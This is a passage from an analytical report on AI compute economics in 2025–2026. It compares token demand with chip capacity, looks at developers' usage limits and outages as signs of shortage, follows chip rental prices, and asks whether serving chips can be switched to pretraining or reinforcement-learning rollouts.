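years. At Epoch AI's growth rates, tenfold a year for demand and 3.4-fold for capacity, a 36-fold lead lasts about 3.3 years, until 2029.

Google's figures suggest that demand has grown more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives a monthly total of 980 trillion tokens for June 2025, more than double the total for May. The monthly total therefore rose at least 6.5-fold in the year from May 2025, but only 3.3-fold in the eleven months from June.

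More recent numbers cover only outside developers whose software calls Google's models directly. These calls used seven billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports 16 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and nearly 32 billion for the third. Usage therefore grew about 4.6-fold in a year, still faster than capacity but by a much smaller margin. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic peaked in late 2025 and then declined, but the platform is small and its customers may just have moved to other providers.

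The choice of growth rate turns out to matter more than almost anything else:

| Starting assumptions | Capacity divided by demand | Years to crossing at 10-fold growth | Years to crossing at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output | 36 | 3.3 | 12 |
| 128,000 input tokens per 1,000 output | 13 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| 8,000 input tokens, models four times as costly, half the chips busy | 4.5 | 1.4 | 5 |

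The last row is closer to what a frontier developer faces. Output from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as output from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, charges little more than cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. Many Blackwell chips are also used for training or for work unrelated to language models. However, the 60 percent of the world's AI compute that isn't Blackwell can serve users too, and many of today's tokens come from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6.

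Averages over a day or a month also understate demand in the busiest hours. In Liu and colleagues' sample, which came entirely from the United States, Copilot traffic at its daytime peak was four to five times its overnight level. A provider needs enough chips for the peak unless it can make some users wait. At tenfold growth, the crossing comes about eight months sooner if worldwide demand at the peak is twice the average.

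Epoch AI's 3.4-fold rate holds the model and its context length fixed, so capacity can grow faster than the number and speed of chips. If better software and smaller models of equal quality also doubled the work each chip could do every year, demand growing tenfold a year would take about nine years to catch up with capacity instead of 3.3. Agents seem to waste plenty of compute that could be saved. Bai and colleagues had each agent attempt the same problem four times, and the most expensive attempt typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and in the expensive attempts agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

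But people also find new uses for tokens as they get cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. If a developer halves the cost of an agent's step, its customers may run agents for twice as many steps. Because the agent's history grows with each step, later steps cost more, so the extra steps can more than cancel the saving.

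All these projections assume that people keep paying current prices, but a real shortage would raise prices and so reduce demand. Some customers already find the cost hard to bear. Agarwal and colleagues report that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that some companies treat tokens as a cost to cap. At JetBrains, an engineer who doubled their token use from one week to another made only about 10 percent more commits, which record finished changes to code. This is a correlation, and commits don't measure planning or research, but it suggests that companies could cut a lot of use without losing much recorded output. A moderate price rise might therefore reduce demand considerably. Subscriptions weaken this effect, because customers on a flat monthly fee pay nothing extra for longer agent sessions until they reach a usage limit.

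A particular company could still run short of compute. The 36-fold margin is for all the world's Blackwell chips combined, and a developer whose customers run long agent sessions on very large models can run out while chips elsewhere are idle or used for short queries. The developer can use a rival's spare capacity only if the rival is willing to rent it out.

Token counts can't show a shortage of serving compute because they include only the requests that providers served. A customer who gives up after reaching a limit adds nothing to the total. A chip shortage at Google in 2026 would have slowed its token growth, just as weaker demand would have.

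## Usage limits, outages and chip rents as signs of shortage

Developers' caps on customer usage, outages and chip rents can show a shortage that token counts miss. On this evidence, Anthropic very probably ran short of serving capacity in the spring of 2026. The evidence is weaker for other developers, and by November the chip rental market had begun to ease.

### When a limit means a shortage

A shortage exists when customers want to buy more at the posted price than sellers will supply. High cost is a different problem, because customers can still buy as much as they are willing to pay for. *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the data company Cloudera in which 89 percent of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans during the year because of token costs. Those organisations faced a cost problem rather than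 a shortage, and those that scaled back left more capacity for others.

It is hard to tell whether a usage limit on a flat-fee subscription reflects a chip shortage or an effort to control costs. Some subscribers will always use far more than they pay for, so a developer would want a cap even if half its chips were idle.

Anthropic gave reasons of this sort in July 2025, when it announced that weekly limits would start on 28 August. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers. It said that some customers were running its coding agent, Claude Code, day and night, that others were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. The notice is compatible with a shortage, since chips serving that customer couldn't serve anyone else, but Anthropic would have lost money on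 the customer even with chips to spare.

Customers can also lose access for safety reasons unrelated to capacity. The research firm Futurum's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* describes one such case, in which an Anthropic model was shut down worldwide within hours of a government letter, in a dispute over a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards).

Other limits push users to pay more. In May 2026 Google tied the limits for Gemini, its film-making tool Flow and its coding tool Antigravity to the compute each request takes. The base plan had included 1,000 free credits for these tools, but customers now had to buy credits, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is getting worse as Google and Anthropic nerf AI models*. Anyone who pays can continue, so this is closer to a price rise than a shortage.

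The time of day when a usage limit applies helps show its cause. A limit aimed at resellers should apply all day, whereas one caused by a chip shortage should apply mainly when most customers are at work. Outages during surges in demand are harder to explain as a pricing decision than limits are, because companies don't plan outages.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies in 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had grown so much that it was "out of GPUs" (chips like the H100), a remark included in the investor Tunguz's collection of executives' statements on capacity. Altman was explaining why subscribers paying $200 a month would get a new model, GPT-4.5, before those paying $20, who had to wait for more chips to arrive. In March OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and demand was so high that Altman announced temporary limits on its use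 and postponed its release to free users. At the start of April he warned that capacity problems would delay new products and sometimes slow the service.

This was a shortage in the strict sense, at least for the $20 subscribers, who were already paying OpenAI's price for its newest models but had to wait for GPT-4.5. The wait lasted only about a week, and OpenAI went on releasing models throughout the year.

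Cloud companies described similar trouble. Safra Catz, then running Oracle, said in March 2025 that the company was "waving off customers or scheduling them out into the future". In October Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the company might have chips in storage that it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power ready. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that capacity was what worried its leaders most, and he listed power, land and supply chains among the constraints.

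These remarks are good evidence that compute was scarce, but poor evidence of how much serving contributed to the shortage. Oracle's customers rent chips to train models as well as to run them. Executives also have a reason to stress unmet demand, because it reassures investors that the new data centres will be profitable. Nadella's remark is the most informative, since it is awkward for a company to admit that it has chips sitting idle in a warehouse. He places the bottleneck in electricity and buildings, which a training cluster needs as much as a serving one.

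### Claude in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's annualised sales, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026. The Information reported that Claude's uptime, the share of time it was working, had slipped because server capacity had not kept up with demand. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company. The dispute brought in more users, and a record number of people signed up, The Independent reported in *Anthropic throttles Claude as demand for ChatGPT rival surges* (2026).

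Anthropic first tried to move customers to quieter hours by doubling off-peak limits until 28 March, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Hit a New Reality of AI Rationing*. In late March it also tightened its five-hour session limits at busy times, which LongYield's *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026) gives as weekdays from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote that the company was changing the limits "to manage growing demand for Claude", in a notice quoted by PCWorld's *Claude’s sudden surge in users is slowing it down for everyone* (2026). Some heavy users reached a five-hour limit in 20 minutes.

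The timing of the limits is the strongest sign that chips were short. The restricted window covers 30 of the 168 hours in a week. If Anthropic had only wanted to limit use by its least profitable customers, it would have had no reason to relax the rule at 2 p.m. or give away extra use at night.

Even so, Anthropic took a second step in the same weeks that looks more like a defence of its prices. It stopped OpenClaw and some other outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. An agent running through such a tool can keep working while its owner sleeps, and Anthropic earns more if the owner pays by the token, so the ban would have made sense even without a shortage.

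Outage reports give a rough measure of the strain. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* found that Downdetector, a website where users report faults, received almost no reports about Claude in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly three times as many came in March as in February. The reports clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models.

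A service with more users gets more reports even if it fails no more often, so some of the rise in reports about Claude reflects its popularity. But growth alone evidently doesn't force reports up. ChatGPT also grew, and its median daily count fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, by which time OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly users. New features and software faults can also bring a service down, and a count of complaints can't distinguish those outages from ones caused by a lack of chips.

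In April, Anthropic said that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry" and that its expanded partnership with Amazon and Google would bring significant new capacity within months, according to Fortune (2026). But it attributed the complaints about Claude Code to specific technical causes, which it had described in a published review, rather than to a shortage of compute. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic degraded its models to cope with demand.

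Serving costs also affected Anthropic's release plans. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public, quoted by The Information, Anthropic called its next flagship model, Claude Mythos, "very expensive" to serve and said the model would have to become much more efficient before general release. The cost of serving was holding back the model's release rather than its training, which was far enough along for Anthropic to draft an announcement.

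Some developers were shorter of compute than others. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Fortune, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI's revenue chief told staff in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by failing to secure enough compute. A rival's memo is not a neutral source, but a company that doubles its limits probably has the chips to do so. The contrast suggests that Anthropic's shortage came partly from cautious ordering and an unexpected rush of customers, and that P1 can hold for one developer but not another in the same month.

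### Limits after the spring

GitHub paused new sign-ups for Copilot in April 2026, according to LongYield. Turning away people who are ready to pay fits the definition of a shortage. The pause would also make sense if the subscription were priced too low for agents, because each new customer would then add to the losses.

Later, in the summer, OpenAI removed a five-hour cap on the Work and Codex products for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, then restored it in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026). The site collects complaints about AI, so it is better evidence of users' annoyance than of OpenAI's reasons for the changes. Some of those users also thought the usage meter was faulty. If so, a few of them may have been cut off before they had used their full allowance.

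Meanwhile, many companies had unused computing power. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) surveyed people who worked at or consulted for organisations with at least 100 employees. Among enterprises running AI in production, 81 percent said in September that the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. These chips are held by companies that use AI, so they don't relieve a developer's shortage unless somebody rents them out.

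### What chip rents measure

A chip's rent is the price of using it for an hour. When companies want more chips than are available, rents should rise until some companies rent fewer or none. A rise in rents is therefore a sign that compute has become scarcer, and unlike a usage limit, it doesn't depend on one company's subscription terms.

The rental price of chips is still an imperfect test of P1. The same chip may train a model for one renter and run one for the next renter's customers, so a rise in price could come from demand for training. The price also depends on the length of the contract and the number of chips, which made a large difference in 2026. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports SemiAnalysis's finding that almost all new chips went into five-year contracts for most of the year, because large AI laboratories and cloud companies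 could raise money more easily than smaller renters. According to SemiAnalysis, the market for shorter contracts nearly stopped, and the few remaining deals set distorted prices.

Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero" in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's review of companies that rent out chips. That is an exaggeration, but a young company looking for a one-year lease could have found almost no GPUs available, whatever the average rent. An established developer with a five-year contract might have noticed only that the next contract was more expensive.

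### The rise in rents and the November fall

Epoch AI reported that chip rents rose by about 30 percent between the start of the year and May. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 indicates the level by early summer. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, let the site for $1.25 billion a month after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the rent is roughly $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI's middle estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024 was $1.95.

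The steepest increase came later. According to Ornn, which tracks completed rental deals, the rent for the B200, a Blackwell chip, was 48 percent higher in late November than in late August, even after falling from its peak. SpaceX资讯 (2026), an account on a Chinese investors' forum, reproduces the figures from the news service Cailianshe in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. These figures imply that the B200 rented for about $6.10 an hour in August and nearly $10 at its peak. The other peaks in the table are calculated the same way. The B300 is a newer Blackwell chip than the B200, and the H200 is an older design, essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

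| Chip | Date of peak | Hourly rent at peak | Hourly rent in late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | about $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | 8 November | about $9.95 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| H200 | 11 November | about $7.80 | $6.53 | 16% |

SemiAnalysis tracks contract rents separately and found that rents for B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10 percent in November. This was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts.

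SpaceX cut its asking price for small customers too, from $15–$15.50 per Blackwell chip per hour to $10–$12, about what Anthropic and Google already paid for much larger quantities. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering these chips to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rent. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, treats the two events as an early warning of surplus.

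A week later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups had quietly begun trying to rent out servers. The startups may have ordered too much, or they may have wanted to profit from the rise in rents since August. A startup that leased B200s at $6.10 an hour could sublet them in November for about $9 and keep the difference. Startups would do that in a tight or slack market, as long as the rent was worth more to them than the computing.

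### Glut, new chips or the end of a premium

Chip rents in late November did not look like those in a glut, when rents should fall for nearly everyone and data-centre owners should struggle to fill their space. The B200's rent remained far above its August level, and SemiAnalysis, which assumes a rent of about $12 for the GB300 in its model, still expected new Blackwell projects to earn good returns. Jeff Clarke, chief operating officer of Dell, predicted that demand would exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, though Dell sells servers and so has an interest in predicting strong demand. By contrast, a trading head at Goldman Sachs called oversupply the biggest medium-term risk.

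There is some evidence of weaker demand. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that its customers' spending on tokens jumped 42 percent in July, then grew only 1.5 percent over August and September combined and 1.65 percent in October. According to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), Ramp's index draws on transactions at more than 85,000 American businesses, and spending by the heaviest spenders peaked in July. The top 1 percent accounted for about four fifths of what these businesses paid OpenAI and Anthropic. Eric Glyman, who helps run Ramp, thinks much office work doesn't need a cleverer model, so price cuts no longer bring in enough new use to make up for the lost revenue.

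Use can grow faster than spending, however. In the week to 15 November, token spending was 12 percent higher than a month earlier, while use had grown 27 percent and the average price had fallen 11 percent. Chips have to process the tokens whatever customers pay for them, so flat revenue in the early autumn was poor evidence that chips were idle. Growth of 27 percent a month would multiply use about eighteenfold in a year, though one month of data is too little to support that projection.

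Falling token prices are a better argument against a serving shortage. Anthropic's average price per million tokens dropped from $1.46 in late August to $0.75 in late November, while the rent on a B200 rose by almost half. A company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to halve its prices. But the average can fall even if list prices stay the same, because customers may move to smaller models or cheaper cached input may make up a larger share of tokens.

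A change of chip generation explains part of the November news. Anthropic was giving up old chips while increasing its total compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) that from December Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity had arrived. At Ornn's late-November rent, 50,000 H200s would cost about $240 million a month, less than 8 percent of that sum. Anthropic's executives told analysts that the SpaceX agreement would not run past mid-2027, but Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said Anthropic had told him it would very probably stay and wanted far more capacity.

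But in Ornn's figures the B300, the newest of the three chips, fell the most. If new chips were pushing out old ones, the oldest should have fallen the most. Some renters may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation, due in large numbers in 2027, but that should have affected the B200 just as much, and the B200 fell the least.

The evidence fits the end of a scarcity premium better than a drop in demand. While short leases were almost impossible to find, small renters paid SpaceX about $3 to $5.50 an hour more than its large customers did. New supply then gave them alternatives. Nvidia was working with several smaller cloud companies to open more than 600 megawatts, mostly on leases of one to three years. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts and planned to offer short leases. New American export rules had also freed about 300 megawatts previously let to foreign customers. By early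 December, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and bargain over the price. SemiAnalysis therefore interprets the 10 percent fall as the market finding a proper price once trading resumed, rather than as a drop in demand.

Much of that capacity was still to come, so November's prices partly reflect what renters expected for 2027. JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise 43 percent, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, after growing 61 percent in 2026. Parekh expects the new export rules to increase US supply in the short term. If developers' revenue disappoints at the same time, the loss of the premium could turn out to be the start of a glut.

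Musk's explanation was that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, while large clusters with the fast connections needed for training were getting more expensive, sometimes by a lot. The average rent on SpaceX's chips was still rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*. Musk rents out chips, so he benefits if people believe this, and the 50,000 H200s are an exception, a large cluster offered below the market rent. But his own attempt to rent chips fits his claim. On 5 December he publicly asked to rent GB300s that were already running, so that they could serve users of xAI's Grok and the part of the larger Colossus 2 site not rented to others could be used entirely for training.

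A single rack of 72 chips can serve a large model, so a shortage confined to serving should have kept rents high for small clusters too. If Musk is right about both small and large clusters, the scarcest compute by the end of November was the kind developers want for training.

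## Whether chips that serve users could train models instead

Musk wanted to rent chips for Grok's users so that he could use the rest of Colossus 2 entirely for training. He would gain nothing from the swap if any chip could do either job equally well. Pretraining needs many chips in one place, or connected by very fast links, for weeks or months. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning can use almost any chip that is free for an hour. Premise P2, that the chips serving users could train models, holds much better for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

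### What pretraining and serving need

In pretraining, groups of chips process different parts of a batch of text at the same time. Each group calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight, showing how to change that weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups have to combine their gradients before any of them can start the next batch. They do this many thousands of times, and the slowest chip or link limits how fast they can go.

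*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which introduces *PULSE*, a method for training across distant sites, gives a gradient size of 128 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would have 4 terabytes of gradients. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that links between data centres often carry 10 to 200 gigabits per second. Sending 4 terabytes one way would take almost three minutes on the fastest of these links and nearly an hour on the slowest. Inside a cluster, the machines can divide the transfer among themselves because each has its own fast link. Distance makes training harder but does not prevent it, since developers can also build faster links between sites or exchange gradients less often.

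The number of chips needed for training depends on the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The same paper says that Google, Meta, xAI and others have built training clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

Serving needs no such coordination because copies of the model can work independently, though each needs enough fast memory for its weights and its users' caches. The developer also needs spare copies for busy hours, and prefers to run copies close enough to users that the network adds little delay. An extra tenth of a second matters to someone talking to a voice assistant, but hardly to someone waiting ten minutes for an agent.

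A cluster built for pretraining can almost always serve users, but many serving sites can't pretrain a frontier model. In a shortage, it is therefore easier to switch chips from pretraining to serving than to switch them back.

### Chips and sites that can't switch

Small sites are one reason chips that serve users can't always train models instead. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were looking for data centres of only 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while their gigawatt projects were under construction. ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which attributes the news to CNBC, notes that both companies had spent the previous year signing deals for hundreds of megawatts or more.

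At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, such a site would hold 20,000 to 30,000. That is over ten times what DeepSeek used for V3, so the site could train a respectable model and run large experiments. But Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, is ten to fifteen times larger. To pretrain at that scale, a developer would have to connect a dozen small sites, which would probably be far apart, with very fast links.

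Older chips are less of a problem. They can still pretrain, but they use more electricity for the same work, and in a run that mixes generations the newest chips have to wait for the oldest. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a May 2026 interview that the company gives each generation of chip the work it does best (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Old chips can serve small models, run experiments and generate rollouts, so they remain useful for research even when they aren't wanted for the final run.

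Some chips are designed only for inference, including OpenAI's Jalapeño. OpenAI announced the chip's first measured results in August 2026. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that at its peak it generated more tokens per kilowatt, with less delay, than the commercial systems OpenAI compared it with. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, also writes that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different chips, networks and power. Jalapeño could presumably generate rollouts, since that is inference, but it can't replace the chips in a pretraining cluster. It was still at an early stage in December, when The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to put Jalapeño chips in a data centre belonging to SB Energy, one of its suppliers.

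The developer may also be unable to reassign the chips behind the cloud companies' own services.

| Chips | Pretraining a frontier model | Rollouts | Serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cluster of new chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large cluster of older chips | Yes, at higher cost | Yes | Yes |
| Sites of 20 to 30 megawatts | Only with very fast links between them | Yes | Yes |
| Inference-only chips | No | Probably | Yes |
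| Chips a cloud company runs for its own customers | No | No | Yes |

The table describes chips that already exist. Over several years, a developer that expected fewer users could buy training chips instead of inference chips, and build large sites instead of small ones.

No developer has published how many of its serving chips fall into each row, so outsiders can't tell what fraction could pretrain its next model.

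### Software and contracts

Researchers can't use even a suitable chip unless their software runs on it. Anthropic's prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns work to Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini quotes the company as saying this took years of significant investment. Rao said Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips for both research and serving, and can change the allocation "on a relatively short time horizon". OpenAI is also developing software to run its models on different suppliers' chips, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*.

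Rao was describing his company's strengths a few months before it offered shares to the public. Moving a job from one kind of chip to another is also easier than spreading one job across all of them. If Anthropic frees 50,000 TPUs in one place and 50,000 Nvidia GPUs in another, it has room for two medium-sized jobs, but not necessarily for a run that needs 100,000 matching chips.

Most contracts make spare serving chips more likely to go to research. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Once a chip is delivered, leaving it idle saves little except perhaps some electricity. If customers don't need the chip and the developer can't sublet it, research is the obvious use. A developer with a short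 lease can return the chip instead, in which case research gains no computing capacity from the fall in demand.

A short notice period also makes a cluster riskier for a long training run. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month contract with SpaceX lasts until May 2029, but that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could lose the cluster partway through a four-month pretraining run. It could save its progress and continue elsewhere, but only if it had another cluster of the right size. Serving is less risky because the company can move copies of a model one at a time.

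### Spare capacity at night

People use AI mostly when they are at work. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, Greenwich time, and lower overnight and at weekends. Alderson (2026) points out in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Claude is busiest during the afternoon in Europe and the morning in the United States, when people in both places are working. A provider that buys enough chips for those hours has more than it needs at other times.

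If demand is D on average and D_peak at its highest, and the provider owns just enough chips for the peak, then

$$\text{fraction of chip-hours free} = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{peak}}}$$

DeepSeek published the figures needed to work this out for one day in early 2025. By its account, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, it served users on all its nodes during the daytime peak, then reduced the number at night and gave the rest to research and training. A node is a machine with eight H800s. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, the service used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. The chip-hours left for research were

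$$(278 - 226.75) \times 8 \times 24 = 9{,}840$$

out of 53,376, or 18 percent.

This is equivalent to 410 extra chips all day, a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. But if usage stayed at its peak for sixteen hours and then fell to a single lower level, the spare capacity was about 1,230 chips for eight hours each night. At 25 percent utilisation, those chips could perform about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP a night. That is enough for a useful experiment, such as training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens, but far less than a frontier run needs.

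These chips would be awkward to use for a large training run. The run could save its progress every morning and resume in the evening, but if other chips worked on it all day, it would have to adjust to a different cluster size twice a day. Short experiments, evaluations and rollouts fit into a night much more easily.

Other services have larger swings. Gao and colleagues use a day of traffic from Microsoft in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. A provider with just enough chips for that minute would have 41 percent of its chip-hours free over the day. It would have to keep some of that capacity in reserve because traffic also jumps from one second to the next, and in one five-minute window the busiest second had more than four times the window's average load.

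Providers can fill idle hours with customers' work instead of research. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026) describes serving traffic that shifts at night from chats to batches of agent work that nobody is waiting for. Anthropic also encouraged off-peak use in March by doubling its limits for those hours. The more successful such offers are, the less compute is left for research, although moving work out of the peak can also reduce the number of chips the provider needs. The Workload-Router-Pool paper also cites SageServe, which forecasts demand at Microsoft's scale and saves 25 percent of GPU-hours by adjusting the number of chips in advance. That is close to the 18 percent that DeepSeek freed.

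If the hypothetical developer that uses 1.0 million chips for serving at the peak had a daily cycle like DeepSeek's, it would get the equivalent of 184,000 chips back for research. Counting every serving chip as lost to research would overstate the loss by more than a fifth.

### Rollouts on serving chips

Rollouts take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that they took 50 to 76 percent of each step in its tests, and Gao and colleagues measured over 70 percent for models learning to act as agents. Weight updates, like pretraining, need closely connected chips, but rollouts can run on chips without those connections because the model generates each one separately.

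Rollouts can run far from the chips that update the model. The rollout chips send back text, which is small, and need a copy of the new weights after each update. Copying all the weights would be slow, but reinforcement learning changes them very little at a time. Most of the changes are too small to alter a weight once the chip has rounded it to 16 bits, so *PULSE* sends only the weights that did change. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of the weights stayed the same from one update to the next. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that sending only the changed weights cuts traffic about a hundredfold.

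Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained a model this way. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), clusters in the United States and Europe generated the rollouts without a direct connection to the training cluster. Each downloaded the changes to the weights from ordinary cloud storage and rebuilt the latest version. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, provided the inference.

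Some developers already use the same chips for customers and rollouts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single fleet that handles customers' requests, internal use, evaluations and rollouts, while a separate group of chips updates the weights. When customers are busy, such a fleet has less capacity for rollouts unless the developer adds chips or makes customers wait. This is the most direct competition between serving and training, because moving a chip from one to the other requires little more than sending it different requests.

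Rollouts are also easy to interrupt. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generated them on spot GPUs, spare chips that a cloud company rents out at a discount and can take back at any time. The system collects each token as it is generated, so if a chip is taken back, another can continue from the unfinished text. Compared with using only reserved chips, it trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast and processed 28 to 49 percent more tokens for the same money. *Spotlight* (2026) reports a 71.5 percent discount on spot GPUs. They are usually scattered over many machines connected by slow links, so they suit rollouts but not weight updates.

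Gao and colleagues went further and ran rollouts on chips that were serving users at the same time. Their system, ROSE, keeps the serving model and the model in training on the same chip. A controller lets rollouts run only when the service is responding faster than its targets require. If serving suddenly needs more memory, the system takes it from the rollouts. The table shows how much faster training was with ROSE than on the developer's own training chips alone. Of the two training methods in the table, GRPO generates a fixed number of rollouts, while DAPO continues until it has enough tasks on which some attempts scored better than others.

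| Parameters | Training chips | Serving chips borrowed, at most | Speed-up with GRPO | Speed-up with DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| 32 billion | 48 | 64 | 1.46 | 3.31 |

Borrowing at least doubled the number of chips in each case, but GRPO training ran less than 1.5 times as fast as before. Serving users took priority on the borrowed chips, and weight updates ran only on the training chips. Still, the speedup required no new hardware.

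The service met its response-time targets throughout, but it got slower. With the larger model, the time per token in the slowest 1 percent of cases rose by 27 percent compared with a system that ran no rollouts. A developer whose users already complain about speed might not accept the slowdown.

Gao and colleagues also tried handing whole chips over to training whenever traffic fell. This worked badly because a chip needs tens of seconds to reload a model, and users return within seconds. For the larger model, 1 percent of users waited more than 2.4 seconds for the first token, against a target of one second. DeepSeek mostly avoids this problem because it reassigns chips according to the daily cycle of traffic, so a half-minute reload hardly matters.

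It is uncertain how much idle serving capacity a frontier developer could use for training. Gao and colleagues say serving chips use only 18.9 percent of their computing capacity on average, but they measured this by replaying recorded traffic to a small model on eight H800s. Frontier models are far larger. A company that is turning customers away at midday also has little spare capacity at that hour.

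Adding more chips also stops helping at some point, because some rollouts take much longer than others and the chips that finish early have to wait. *TAILROLL* reports that chips sat idle for 17 to 57 percent of the rollout stage in its tests. Developers can start the next rollouts before the slow ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

### How quickly serving can displace training

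A developer can move chips from rollouts, evaluations, data generation and small experiments to serving within hours, and move them back as quickly. A surge in users that lasts a week need not delay a model by much, since the developer can make up the lost rollouts later if it has spare capacity. If the surge lasts for months, the developer must either release the model later or stop its training earlier, because reinforcement learning comes between pretraining and release.

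Serving takes longer to displace pretraining. The developer has usually reserved the cluster months in advance, and removing some of the chips would slow or stop the whole run, so it makes more sense to take chips from rollouts and experiments first. A run that hasn't started is at greater risk. If the cluster intended for it is serving users, the run must wait until the developer finds other chips to serve them, so a developer that wants to train might rent serving capacity from another company.

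In the short run, serving users on inference-only chips, on platforms that a cloud company controls, or at small scattered sites takes no compute from pretraining. If a developer moves users to these from a large cluster, it frees chips in that cluster for the next pretraining run. OpenAI could gain pretraining capacity by moving users to Jalapeño, provided it didn't fill the freed chips with new users.

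## How developers say they divide chips between users and research

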